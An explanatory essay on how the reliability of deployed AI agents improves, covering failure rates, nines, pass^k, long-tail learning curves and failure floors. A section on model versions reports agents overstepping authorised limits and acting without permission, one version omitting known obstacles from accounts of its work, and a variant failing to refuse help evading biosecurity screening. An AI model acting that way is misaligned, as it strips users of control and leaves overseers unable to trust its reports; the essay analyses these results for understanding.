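# How the reliability of deployed AI agents improves: rare failures, and how to tell a plateau from slow progress

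## What counts as a reliable agent, and what would a plateau be?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal in repeated steps: it plans, acts, observes the result and plans again. A driverless car acts by steering and braking, and a customer-service agent built on a large language model acts by sending messages and querying databases. Companies now sell the services of both, and both handle common situations well and fail mostly in rare ones. An agent's reliability is how consistently it succeeds over many attempts in real use. Its failure rate may keep shrinking towards zero, however slowly, or it may reach a plateau, where it stops improving at a level above zero. Slow progress and a plateau can look the same over a short record.

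*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, uses the loop to distinguish using an agent from asking a language model a single question, and counts self-driving cars and chess engines among the systems that have it. In a language-model agent, the model plans, and the surrounding software, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and returns the results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, treats the model and harness together as the agent under test. Changing the harness can therefore change the failure rate even if the model stays the same.

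### Failures, exposure and nines

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by exposure, the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, measured in tasks attempted, hours run or miles driven. Suppose a fleet of driverless cars has four crashes in two million miles one year and six crashes in six million miles the next. The failure rate has halved, from two crashes per million miles to one, even though the number of crashes has risen by half. Geer (2015), relaying Jardine's argument about the safety of cyberspace, warns that counts of events per unit of time mislead for this reason.

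The mix of tasks an agent receives matters as much as the number. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability relative to an operational profile, meaning the probability of meeting each possible task in practice. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of routine requests and 40% of unusual ones. If the share of unusual requests rises from 5% to 20%, its overall failure rate rises from about 3% to nearly 9%, even though the agent hasn't changed. A company's failure rate can rise in this way when it extends its service to a harder city or more demanding customers.

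Engineers measure high reliability in nines. Each nine is a tenfold cut in the failure rate, so 90% success is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. A failure rate of *f* corresponds to −log₁₀ *f* nines. Over a million requests, three nines leave 1,000 failures and five nines leave 10. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this difference as critical wherever a single failure has serious consequences.

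A reliability figure in nines means little without its unit of exposure, such as a task or a day. Terence Tao's post *Nines of safety: a proposed unit of measurement of risk* (2021) notes that the number of nines falls with longer exposure or more people exposed. If an agent has three nines per task and performs 100 tasks a day, with independent failures, its probability of getting through a day without a failure is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, which is one nine per day.

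### Two agents that succeed 90% of the time

Testers usually report pass@1, the average share of single attempts that succeed. An agent that tries 50 tasks once each and solves 40 has a pass@1 of 80%. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents on serving simulated shop and airline customers, introduced a stricter measure called pass^k, the probability that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. The two measures are equal when *k* is 1, but pass^k falls quickly as *k* grows. In an example from Anthropic, an agent with a 75% chance of succeeding on each attempt has a pass^3 of 0.75³, or about 42%.

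To estimate pass^k, testers run each task *n* times and count the successes, *c*. The estimate for each task is the share of all possible sets of *k* runs that contain only successes, which is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). For example, five runs of a task contain ten pairs. If four of the runs succeed, six of those pairs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 for that task is 60%.

Pass^k is easy to confuse with pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits a programmer who can test ten candidate programs automatically and keep one that works. Brooker (2026) objects that pass@k is "exponentially forgiving". His example is a six-sided die, which has an 84% chance of showing at least one six in ten throws, though nobody would call it good at throwing sixes. He argues that users tend to judge an agent that succeeds once in ten attempts by its nine failures.

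An average success rate is not enough to measure reliability, because two agents with the same average can differ in how consistently they solve each task. Suppose a patchy agent always solves 90% of the tasks in a test and never solves the other 10%, while an erratic agent has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both have a pass@1 of 90%. The patchy agent's pass^10 is also 90%, because it solves the same tasks every time, but the erratic agent's is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

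Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn this difference into a score. For each task with success rate *p*, they compute (2*p* − 1)² and then average over tasks. The patchy agent scores 1 and the erratic agent 0.64. They prefer patchy failures because developers can find the bad tasks and repair or exclude them, but that preference holds only if someone can identify those tasks in advance. When a failure is easy to detect and harmless to undo, the erratic agent has an advantage, because a second try raises its success rate to 99%, while retrying doesn't help the patchy agent. The two agents differ only when a task is repeated. A user who brings ten different tasks, drawn at random from the same mix, has a 35% chance of seeing all ten succeed with either agent.

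Rabanser and colleagues accept that all this would stop mattering for an agent with perfect accuracy, since an agent that never fails is consistent by definition. But they say current agents are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tests.

Real agents mix the two patterns. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore separates the tasks an agent solves on every run from those it solves only on some. It uses pass^1 to measure capability and pass^n, success on all *n* runs, to measure reliability. Kim and colleagues found very patchy failures in small language models doing school arithmetic. Across thousands of variations of one word problem about juggling balls, about 82% of one model's errors involved a single value, the fraction 2/7.

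### The time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a paper from the research organisation METR, introduced a different measure, the time horizon, which is based on task difficulty. It is the length of task that an agent completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs. If an agent succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, its 50% time horizon is two hours, however long the agent itself takes. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation times human experts on its tasks, fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve of the agent's success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

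An agent's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. Epoch AI, a research institute, gave the best agents of early 2025 a horizon of about an hour at 50% success, about 15 minutes at 80%, and less than a minute at 99%. The last figure is an extrapolation from the odds of success. Going from 50% to 80% raises the odds from 1:1 to 4:1 and shortened the horizon fourfold, so odds of 99:1 would make it about a hundred times shorter than an hour. Horizons have since grown so much that in May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks. METR still publishes no 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

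A 50% horizon also doesn't show whether the agent succeeds about half the time on each task or reliably succeeds on some tasks and reliably fails on others. METR found that on tasks near the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025), the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. But METR usually runs each task six times, which is too few to show that an agent will almost never fail. An agent with a true success rate of 90% on a task would succeed in all six runs 53% of the time (0.9⁶).

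### How reliable is reliable enough?

No agent will reach a failure rate of exactly zero, and no human worker does either. It is therefore only useful to call an agent fully reliable for a given use, meaning that its failure rate is below what that use requires. These requirements vary widely. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. In *New Paper*, a post about the same study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI agents acting on their own in high-stakes settings need three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%), which is their judgement and not a measured threshold. *nines of safety a proposed unit of measurement of risk* recommends aiming for as many nines as one can reasonably expect, without demanding an infinite number.

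The natural reliability target for an agent is often the performance of the person who would otherwise do the job. Human failure rates can be surprisingly high. Epoch AI reports that people complete about 73% of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, and that METR's human testers succeeded on only about half of the one-hour tasks. Such figures are a poor benchmark unless we know how they were produced. Some of METR's testers lacked the relevant expertise, and the pay scheme rewarded quick guesses and giving up early, so an agent that matches them may still be less reliable than the employee whose work it would take over.

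### Three ways for a failure rate to fall

Three hypothetical agents are in steady use, with the same exposure and development effort in every period. All three start with a failure rate of 10% and reach 5% in the second period.

| Period | Exponential fall | Power-law fall | Fall to a floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| 8 | 0.08% | 1.25% | 2.0% |
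| 16 | 0.0003% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

In the exponential column, the failure rate halves every period: *f*(*t*) = 10% × (1/2)^(*t* − 1), so each additional nine of reliability takes the same time, about 3.3 periods. Rabanser and colleagues expect going from 90% to 99% reliability to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. If so, constant effort would produce this curve.

The power-law column follows *f*(*t*) = 10% / *t*. The failure rate reaches 1% in period 10 and 0.1% in period 100, so each nine takes ten times as long as the one before. This is the pattern to expect when the remaining failures come from ever rarer situations. The exponential and power-law falls are both slow approaches, in which the failure rate keeps falling toward zero but by a smaller absolute amount each period.

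In the last column, the failure rate follows *f*(*t*) = 2% + 8% × (3/8)^(*t* − 1). The avoidable failures fall quickly toward zero, leaving a floor of 2%. This is a plateau as long as exposure and development effort continue. If the rate stops falling because the developer has stopped working on it, that isn't evidence of a limit.

At period 4, the power-law agent and the agent with a floor have almost the same failure rate, and the one that will plateau is doing slightly better. Their failure rates diverge only later. METR gives a related reason for not fitting a curve with a ceiling to its time horizons, which is that when only the early part of the curve exists, small differences in the data lead to very different ceilings. Fitting a floor to a short run of failure rates has the same problem.

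A chart of success rates that looks flat is weak evidence of a plateau, because it can hide large reductions in failures. On a chart ten centimetres high that runs from 0 to 100%, an improvement from 90% to 99% raises the line by nine millimetres. Going from 99% to 99.9% raises it by less than one millimetre, and going from 99.9% to 99.99% raises it by less than the thickness of the line. Progress appears to have stopped, although each step made failures ten times rarer. If failure rates are plotted on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the three steps are the same length, and they form a straight line if they took equal times. Kim and colleagues measured two models on one type of arithmetic problem and found failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. Both would sit at the top edge of an ordinary success-rate chart, although one fails 2.4 times as often as the other.

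Ordinary axes can also make progress look too promising. Rabanser and colleagues note that a straight line through their own reliability scores would reach 100% in three years, but they do not believe that projection. A logarithmic failure axis alone is not enough to identify a plateau, because a failure rate that falls as a power law curves on such a chart and looks as if it is levelling off. It becomes a straight line only when the time or exposure axis is logarithmic as well. A failure rate that falls to a floor turns horizontal on either chart, if the record is long enough.

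Writers also use "plateau" more loosely. Rabanser and colleagues describe an "industry-wide plateau" in agent reliability, but they report small improvements over 24 months, which are equally consistent with slow progress.

Anyone deciding what to hand over to an agent needs to know whether the floor on its failure rate is above or below the target. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks can already be useful where a person checks its work. If its failure rate is falling slowly toward the target, the owner can estimate when it will pass the target and plan to remove the checker then. If the rate is settling above the target, waiting will not help, and the owner must keep the checker, narrow the job or look for a different design.

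## Why do rare situations make each further gain slower?

Developers make a deployed agent more reliable mainly by finding its failures and fixing their causes. Failures in common situations appear quickly, so developers fix them early. The remaining failures come from the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of use. Each of these failures takes longer to appear, and fixing it lowers the overall failure rate by less.

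Koopman (2018), a driverless-car safety engineer, compared two imaginary cars in slides for a NASA workshop. Both meet a dangerous surprise once per million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. After a billion miles of testing, the first car has met every kind about ten times, and its developers may have fixed them all. The second car has met only 1% of its kinds. Fixing those reduces its rate from one surprise per million miles to one per 1.01 million, so its test record would look like a plateau even though every fix worked.

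### From one situation to a curve

Koopman's comparison is a special case of a simple model. Suppose an agent fails whenever it meets a type of situation that its developers haven't fixed. The first failure reveals the problem, and the fix is immediate and permanent. Type *i* turns up with probability *p*ᵢ in each unit of exposure, so the probability that it stays hidden for *n* exposures is (1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. While it stays hidden it adds *p*ᵢ to the failure rate, and afterwards it adds nothing. Its expected contribution is therefore *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ, and the expected failure rate is the sum over all types:

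*f*(*n*) = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ

A type that turns up once in 1,000 tasks has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 tasks, but less than a 1% chance of not appearing in 5,000. A type that turns up once in a million tasks will probably not appear in either case. Very common types contribute little to the remaining failures because developers have almost certainly fixed them, and any one very rare type contributes little because it hardly ever occurs. After *n* tasks, a type contributes most when its probability *p*ᵢ is 1/(*n* + 1). For example, after a million miles of driving, the types that individually contribute most are those that turn up about once in a million miles.

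Each term in the sum shrinks to zero as *n* grows, and so does the total. A long tail therefore slows the decline but never causes a plateau by itself. The speed of the decline depends on how the frequencies are spread.

If all types are equally common, with frequency *p*, the failure rate falls exponentially with exposure *n*, as (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Each added nine of reliability, a tenfold cut in the failure rate, then takes the same exposure, about 2.3/*p*. That is 230 million miles for Koopman's first car and 230 billion for the second.

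Frequencies in the real world are often very unequal. A common way to describe them is a power law, also called a Zipf distribution, in which the *i*-th most common type has a frequency proportional to *i*^(−*a*). If the list of types is endless, *a* must be above 1, or the frequencies would add up to infinity. With *a* = 2, the tenth most common type is 100 times rarer than the first, and the hundredth is 10,000 times rarer.

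Treating a frequency of 1/*n* as a sharp cutoff gives an approximate curve, because after *n* exposures developers have met nearly all the failure types that are much more common than this and hardly any that are much rarer. If the *i*th most common type has frequency *p*ᵢ = *c* · *i*^(−*a*), the cutoff falls at the rank *m* where *c* · *m*^(−*a*) = 1/*n*, so *m* = (*cn*)^(1/*a*). The remaining failure rate is the total frequency of all types beyond rank *m*. Replacing that sum with an integral gives approximately *c* · *m*^(1 − *a*) / (*a* − 1). Substituting for *m* gives a failure rate proportional to *n*^(−(1 − 1/*a*)).

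The full sum has the same exponent and changes only the constant in front. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, derives it as

*f*(*n*) ≈ (*c*^(1/*a*) / *a*) · Γ(1 − 1/*a*) · *n*^(−(1 − 1/*a*)),

where Γ is the gamma function, a smooth extension of the factorial. For an agent that starts with every type unfixed and has *a* = 2, this comes to about 0.69/√*n*. The failure rate is 6.9% after 100 exposures, 0.69% after 10,000 and 0.069% after a million.

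### What each nine costs

Under a power law, each additional nine of reliability multiplies the exposure needed by 10^(*a*/(*a* − 1)), which is 100 when *a* = 2 and 1,000 when *a* = 1.5. The number of fixes rises less steeply. Each type causes exactly one failure in this model, so the number of fixes equals the number of types met so far, which grows as *n*^(1/*a*).

| How the frequencies fall | Exposure for each nine, compared with the last | Fixes for each nine, compared with the last | Time per nine if total exposure doubles every six months |
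|---|---|---|---|
| All types equally common | The same | A tenth | Shorter each time |
| Each type rarer than the one before by the same factor | 10 times | The same | 1.7 years |
| As *i*^(−3) | 32 times | 3.2 times | 2.5 years |
| As *i*^(−2) | 100 times | 10 times | 3.3 years |
| As *i*^(−1.5) | 1,000 times | 100 times | 5 years |

When there are infinitely many types of situation, each additional nine of reliability takes at least about ten times as much exposure. Hutter (2021) proves in *Learning Curve Theory* that the failure rate then can't keep falling faster than about 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of situations encountered, however steeply the frequencies of the types decline. The failure rate falls even more slowly when those frequencies decline gradually.

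The last column of the table shows how much the pace of improvement depends on the growth of use. A fleet of constant size with *a* = 2 and a failure rate of 1% after its first year needs 100 times as much total exposure to reach 0.1%, so it gets there in year 100. If the fleet grows so that its total exposure doubles every six months, a hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, or 3.3 years, and a further tenfold reduction in the failure rate, to 0.01%, takes another 3.3 years. The growing fleet's failure rate falls as a power law with miles and exponentially with time, so the same record would show diminishing returns when plotted against miles and steady progress when plotted against dates.

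Growth at that pace can't last, since it multiplies exposure by about 1,000 in five years and by a million in ten. Once the fleet stops growing, the decline in its failure rate will slow sharply. On a chart of failure rate by date, this would look like the start of a plateau, even though the agent has reached no limit and the curve plotted against miles driven hasn't changed.

### The march of nines

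Andrej Karpathy, who worked on driverless cars at Tesla, described the same experience to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025. He called development a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". He said the same applies to serious software, because a mistake there can also do great harm. Rabanser and colleagues expect this pattern in language-model agents too.

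Whether the model supports his claim depends on what counts as work. If work means exposure, the claim holds only when all types are equally common. If it means the number of fixes, the claim holds when each type is rarer than the one before by the same factor. For example, if each type is half as common as the last, every fix halves the remaining failure rate. Each additional nine then takes about 3.3 fixes, though developers must wait ten times as long to find them as they did for the previous nine. Under a power law, the claim fails under both definitions, and with *a* = 2 each nine takes ten times as many fixes as the last.

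Karpathy's rule can still hold per year under a power law if exposure grows exponentially and the effort per fix falls as fast as the number of fixes rises. This is plausible for a company with a growing fleet and software that sorts failures and retrains the model automatically. But the rule would then describe a period of rapid growth and be a poor guide to what happens afterward.

In *The March of Nines*, an essay on his blog The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls the idea that each nine takes the same amount of work "workplace folklore". He reports that some technologists think each nine takes ten times as much work as the last, which is the ratio the model gives for fixes when *a* = 2. Kelly himself claims that nobody reaches the next nine by doing more of the same. For instance, raising a service's uptime from 99.9% to 99.99% takes new layers of redundancy, new monitoring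 and new ways of organising the work.

This is too strong as a claim about necessity, because in the model finding and fixing failures keeps working at every level, though each further nine takes more fixes. It is more convincing as a claim about effort. With *a* = 2 again, a company that has reached three nines with 1,000 fixes made by hand would need about 9,000 more for the fourth and 90,000 more for the fifth, so it would have good reason to look for another method. One such method is redundancy. If a backup takes over whenever the main system fails, and the backup fails independently once in 1,000 times, it adds three nines without anyone discovering a new rare situation. But independence is hard to achieve, since a strange situation that defeats one driving system may well defeat another trained on similar roads.

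Kelly also uses the march of nines to forecast that Waymo, which he estimates has spent about $25 billion over 16 years, will need at least another decade and another $25 billion before one person can support 100,000 of its cars. This forecast depends almost entirely on the rule that each nine takes the same amount of work, which Kelly himself calls folklore. Even under that rule, his figures follow only if Waymo has as many nines left to gain as it has already gained, which he doesn't show. If each nine instead cost ten times the last, the next one alone would cost about nine times everything spent so far.

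### How unequal are the frequencies in practice?

The best direct evidence comes from ordinary software. In a 1984 study of faults in IBM products, Adams found that most of the benefit of preventive repair came from removing a relatively small number of frequent faults, which showed up early in a product's life. For most faults found after hundreds of months of use, he thought the typical user would do better to install the repair only after the fault caused trouble. A fault that takes so long to appear will probably never affect any particular user, but thousands of such faults can keep causing failures across a large customer base.

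Hutter came to the formula through machine learning, where researchers had noticed that the errors of neural networks often fall as a power of the amount of training data. His learner memorises items. It answers correctly if it has seen an item before and errs if the item is new, so it is equivalent to an agent whose developers fix each type the first time it appears. He tried it on the first 20,469 words of a book, where word frequencies followed a power law closely and more than half of the different words appeared only once. The error rate followed a power law reasonably well for a while and then fell faster, because the text contains a limited number of different words. In general, a power law describes the long middle of the record, and the error rate should eventually fall faster than that if no new types arrive.

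Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) applied the same reasoning to language models in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that a network learns separate pieces of knowledge or skill, which they call quanta, and that it learns the most frequently used ones first. They tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned each subtask rather abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, but together these sudden gains produced a smooth power-law decline in the average error across all 500.

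In their model, a network needs several examples of a skill to learn it. This multiplies the exposure required for every nine of reliability but doesn't change the exponent. The same holds if developers notice only half of the failures they could learn from. They need more exposure by a constant factor, but the ratio between the exposure needed for one nine and the next stays the same.

The results for real language models were less clear. Michaud and colleagues inferred an exponent of about 1.08 for the frequencies of the quanta from how prediction error fell across models of different sizes. They then grouped 10,000 predictions by a small model according to the skill each seemed to use, and the sizes of the groups gave an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. In the formula above, an exponent of 1.24 means that each tenfold cut in the error that training can remove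 takes about 150,000 times as much data. At 1.44 the multiple is about 1,900, and at 1.04 it is a one followed by 26 zeros. The theory can therefore forecast little until someone measures the exponent precisely. These figures also concern errors in predicting the next piece of text, not an agent's failures at its job.

Some results suggest that the counting is too pessimistic for neural networks. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quanta model usually underestimates how fast error falls during training. It also considers models in which the skills aren't learned independently. Michaud and colleagues regard the division into separate skills as probably their riskiest assumption, since most of the predictions they examined improved gradually and at several model sizes.

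A record that follows a power law doesn't prove there is a long tail either. Novikov shows that two other mechanisms produce curves of the same shape. One is a mixture of learners that each improve exponentially but at different speeds. Finding out whether rare situations are slowing an agent down requires sorting its failures by cause and counting how often each cause occurs. For driving, the question was unsettled in 2018, when Koopman put a question mark after the words "heavy tail distribution" in his slides.

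### The curse of rarity

Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, argue that the essential problem is the rarity of dangerous events, not the shape of the tail. They say rarity makes these events hard to learn from even after a car has recorded them.

Their argument concerns how neural networks learn. At each training step, software uses a batch of examples to estimate the gradient, the direction in which to adjust the network. If only dangerous events carry useful information about how to avoid danger, ordinary miles add nothing but noise to this estimate. Liu and Feng define the rarity *r* of an event as −log₁₀ of its probability, so a one-in-a-million event has a rarity of 6. They prove that the variance of the gradient is at least 10^*r* times higher when training uses all the data than when it uses only the information from dangerous events. For a one-in-a-million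 event, averaging away the extra noise would take at least a million times as many examples.

The proof assumes, for simplicity, that ordinary data contribute nothing on average and that the typical size of an example's contribution doesn't depend on whether the example is dangerous. Liu and Feng say neither assumption has to hold strictly. They also note that dangerous cases in driving data are often outnumbered by more than a million to one, while the usual methods for rebalancing data handle ratios below about a thousand to one.

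Improvement itself slows further gains, because a safer car has fewer dangerous events to learn from. Similarly, an agent with a 1% failure rate produces a failure to learn from every 100 tasks on average, but at 0.01% it produces one every 10,000.

Koopman's second car partly supports Liu and Feng. Its surprises are all equally common, so their frequencies have no tail, yet a billion miles of testing still barely improves its reliability. But the shape of the frequency distribution determines how quickly later gains come. If that car could drive 230 billion miles, it would gain a nine of reliability, and the next 230 billion would bring another. With power-law frequencies, each nine would take many times more miles than the last.

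### Ways to avoid the wait

The model assumes that an agent learns each type of situation separately, but real agents can do better. Liu and Feng point out that people learn to drive in less than a hundred hours, far too little time to meet most of the rare situations they will later handle. People generalise, and so do neural networks to some degree. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes artificial data in which many different examples follow from the same hidden rules. A network trained on such data improves little until it has enough examples to detect the rules, and then improves rapidly.

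How much generalisation helps depends on its form. If each fix covers 100 situation types of similar frequency, developers reach any given failure rate with a hundredth of the exposure and a hundredth of the fixes. With *a* = 2, this adds one nine at a given exposure, but each further nine still takes 100 times the exposure. Generalisation helps much more if each new version of the underlying model removes half of all remaining failures, rare and common alike. Each nine then takes 3.3 new versions, however long the tail of rare situations is. This possibility matters most for language-model agents, because their developers can replace the whole model as well as patch individual failures.

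Simulation also helps by supplying rare cases sooner than real use would. Novikov works out how a developer should divide a limited number of practice examples among situations of known frequency. In his example, an agent will meet four situations with probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%, and masters each one after seeing it once. Ten practice examples drawn at those natural frequencies would leave an expected failure rate of 6.8%. The best division gives the four situations 33%, 29%, 24% and 14% of the practice and lowers the expected failure rate to 4.0%. As the number of examples grows, the best division approaches equal shares. With equal practice on a finite list of situations, the failure rate falls exponentially, even if the situations' frequencies in use follow a power law.

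Researchers at the University of Michigan (2023) trained virtual vehicles on records of dangerous events in real traffic and had them interact with a driverless car on a test track. They found that this made testing thousands of times faster. If developers could find and fix failures a thousand times faster this way, they would gain one and a half nines with *a* = 2 and one nine with *a* = 1.5. But a simulator can only supply situations that its makers have thought of or that its software can generate from recorded traffic, so developers still have to wait for other situations to occur.

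An agent can also avoid failing in a situation that nobody has fixed if it recognises that the situation is unfamiliar and stops safely or asks for help. Koopman's *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concluded that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving, failing and fixing, and that self-driving cars would need a way to detect surprises. His later *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* called remote assistance the "unlikely hero" of driverless cars, but warned that the industry needs to get serious about how well it works. An agent that hands over safely in 90% of unfamiliar situations gains a nine of reliability at once, but this doesn't help in the other 10%, where the agent carries on without noticing that anything is wrong.

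All these methods make the failure rate fall faster or lower the whole curve. The prediction that the rate eventually reaches zero also assumes that no new types of situation appear and that every fix holds. If new types keep appearing, or old failures keep coming back, the failure rate can level off above zero.

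## What could stop improvement short of full reliability?

The failure rate stops falling if new types of failure appear as fast as developers remove old ones. Other failures come from the task itself, for example when an instruction has two possible meanings, and experience with similar tasks doesn't prevent them.

### When new failures arrive as fast as fixes

Let *f* be the failure rate, *v* the amount that new failure types add to it each month, and *r* the share of the current rate that fixes remove each month. Then

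rate of change of *f* = *v* − *r* × *f*

While the failure rate *f* is high, fixes remove more from it than new types of failure add, so it falls. As it falls, fixes that remove the same share *r* remove a smaller amount, until that amount equals the amount *v* that new types add. The failure rate then settles at *v*/*r*.

Suppose that each month new types of failure add 0.2 failures per thousand tasks, and fixes remove 10% of the remaining rate. The failure rate settles at 0.2/0.1, or 2 per thousand. An agent that starts at 10 per thousand reaches 4.4 after one year, 2.7 after two and 2.2 after three. An agent that starts at 1 per thousand gets worse, with its rate rising toward 2.

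Doubling *r* or halving *v* halves this floor. But another nine of reliability requires a tenfold reduction in *v*/*r*, which developers have to sustain for as long as the agent is in use. A team at the floor still fixes failures every month, but those fixes only keep the failure rate from rising.

If each type causes exactly one failure before developers fix it, as in the model behind the power-law decline, the floor is the rate at which new types appear, because the number of failures equals the number of new types in the long run. Suppose an agent does 10,000 tasks a month and 20 new types appear each month, each causing a failure once per 100,000 tasks on average until it is fixed. These figures give the same *v* and *r* as before, and the agent settles at 20 failures a month, or 2 per thousand tasks. Rarer types would take longer to show up, but the floor would be the same.

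Heavier use can lower this floor if new types appear at a steady rate regardless of use, for instance because websites change. If the agent does 20,000 tasks a month and still meets 20 new types, its failure rate settles at 1 per thousand tasks. But if new customers bring the new types, doubling the use also doubles the number of new types, and the floor stays the same.

### Changes in the world and faulty repairs

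A change in an agent's surroundings can cause failures even if the agent stays the same, as it can with ordinary software. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch because its guidance software, which had worked on Ariane 4, couldn't handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed. Language-model agents depend on many things that other people change. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, lists tools that stop responding, change their data formats or tighten their usage limits. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who then follows it. They recommend retesting the affected parts after any change to a model, prompt or tool. That works for changes the owner knows about, but the owner may not learn of a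 change at another company until the agent fails.

Repairs can also cause failures. Software engineers call this imperfect debugging, meaning that a repair may leave the old fault partly in place or add a new one. *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020) collects several models of it. One, due to Yamada, gives the expected number of failures by time *t* as

*m*(*t*) = *a*(1 − e^(−*bt*))(1 − *α*/*b*) + *αat*

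where *a* is the initial number of faults, *b* is the rate at which each fault comes to light, and *αa* is the number of new faults per unit of time. Differentiating gives a failure rate of *a*(*b* − *α*)e^(−*bt*) + *αa*, which starts at *ab* and settles at *αa*. This is the *v*/*r* balance in other symbols, with *r* = *b* and *v* = *αab*. In another of Yamada's models the total number of faults grows exponentially. The failure rate can then fall at first, but later it rises without limit.

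In both models, new faults arrive over time regardless of how many repairs developers make. If new faults come only from repairs, bad repairs slow the decline without stopping it, as long as a repair is more likely to remove a fault than to add one. *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019) uses the difference between those two probabilities. The software researcher Capers Jones, quoted in the blog post *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), estimated that about 7% of repairs add a new defect, and that the share has exceeded 20% in very complex, badly structured programs. At 7%, clearing 100 faults takes about 108 repairs, because repairing the new faults sometimes adds more. At 20%, it takes 125.

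*An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, documents such chains, in which a change that fixed one broken feature broke another. But on Jones's figures, faulty repairs alone would not cause a plateau in ordinary software. Language models may be more vulnerable, because retraining a model to correct one behaviour can alter many others.

### New versions that are worse in one respect

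OpenAI's recent Astra models improved on one kind of failure but then got worse on another. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was better at finishing tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. It could carry on without asking permission, and it sometimes turned to outside tools when that could be unsafe.

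OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before its planned release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that "there's a trade-off" in anything to do with safety and alignment (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

This kind of trade-off can by itself keep the failure rate well above zero. Suppose developers can adjust only how persistent an agent is. At a cautious setting, it abandons 6% of tasks and oversteps its limits on 1%. At a bold setting, it abandons 1% and oversteps on 6%, and halfway between, it does each on 2.5%. The total failure rate is then 7% at either extreme and 5% in the middle, so no setting brings it near zero. Reducing it further requires a model that can better tell which obstacles it may push through. OpenAI's own results suggest that this is possible. It reported that GPT-6 Astra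 overstepped less than GPT-5.6 Sol and also scored higher on a test of computer use, 72.6% against 65.7%.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after it held back GPT-6.1, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. The new model had setbacks too. OpenAI's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says it did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to omit known obstacles when describing its work. Before release, the outside tester SecureBio found that an early variant running without its external biological filters rarely refused requests for help in evading screening, which earlier models had refused (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused them all.

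Testing before release lowers *v* because users never encounter the failures it catches. But it only catches failures in behaviour that someone thought to test, and shelving a version also withholds its improvements. The Astra releases show that new versions keep bringing new failures, but not where the failure rate would settle, which also depends on how large the new failures are and how quickly OpenAI removes them.

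### Ambiguity, missing information and chance

Suppose a customer with two bookings writes "cancel my booking", and 70% of customers who write this mean the later one. After a million such requests, an agent will have a very precise estimate of that 70%. But if it always cancels the later booking, it will still be wrong 30% of the time. If 5% of all requests are ambiguous in this way, they add 1.5 percentage points to the failure rate, and more experience won't reduce that.

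Asking the customer one question would resolve the ambiguity, unless the customer is away or doesn't know the answer, but an agent that never notices the ambiguity won't ask. Vinay describes language models that settle on one reading without asking, and adds that developers often mistake the result for bad reasoning. An agent that asks about every detail, however, saves its user little work.

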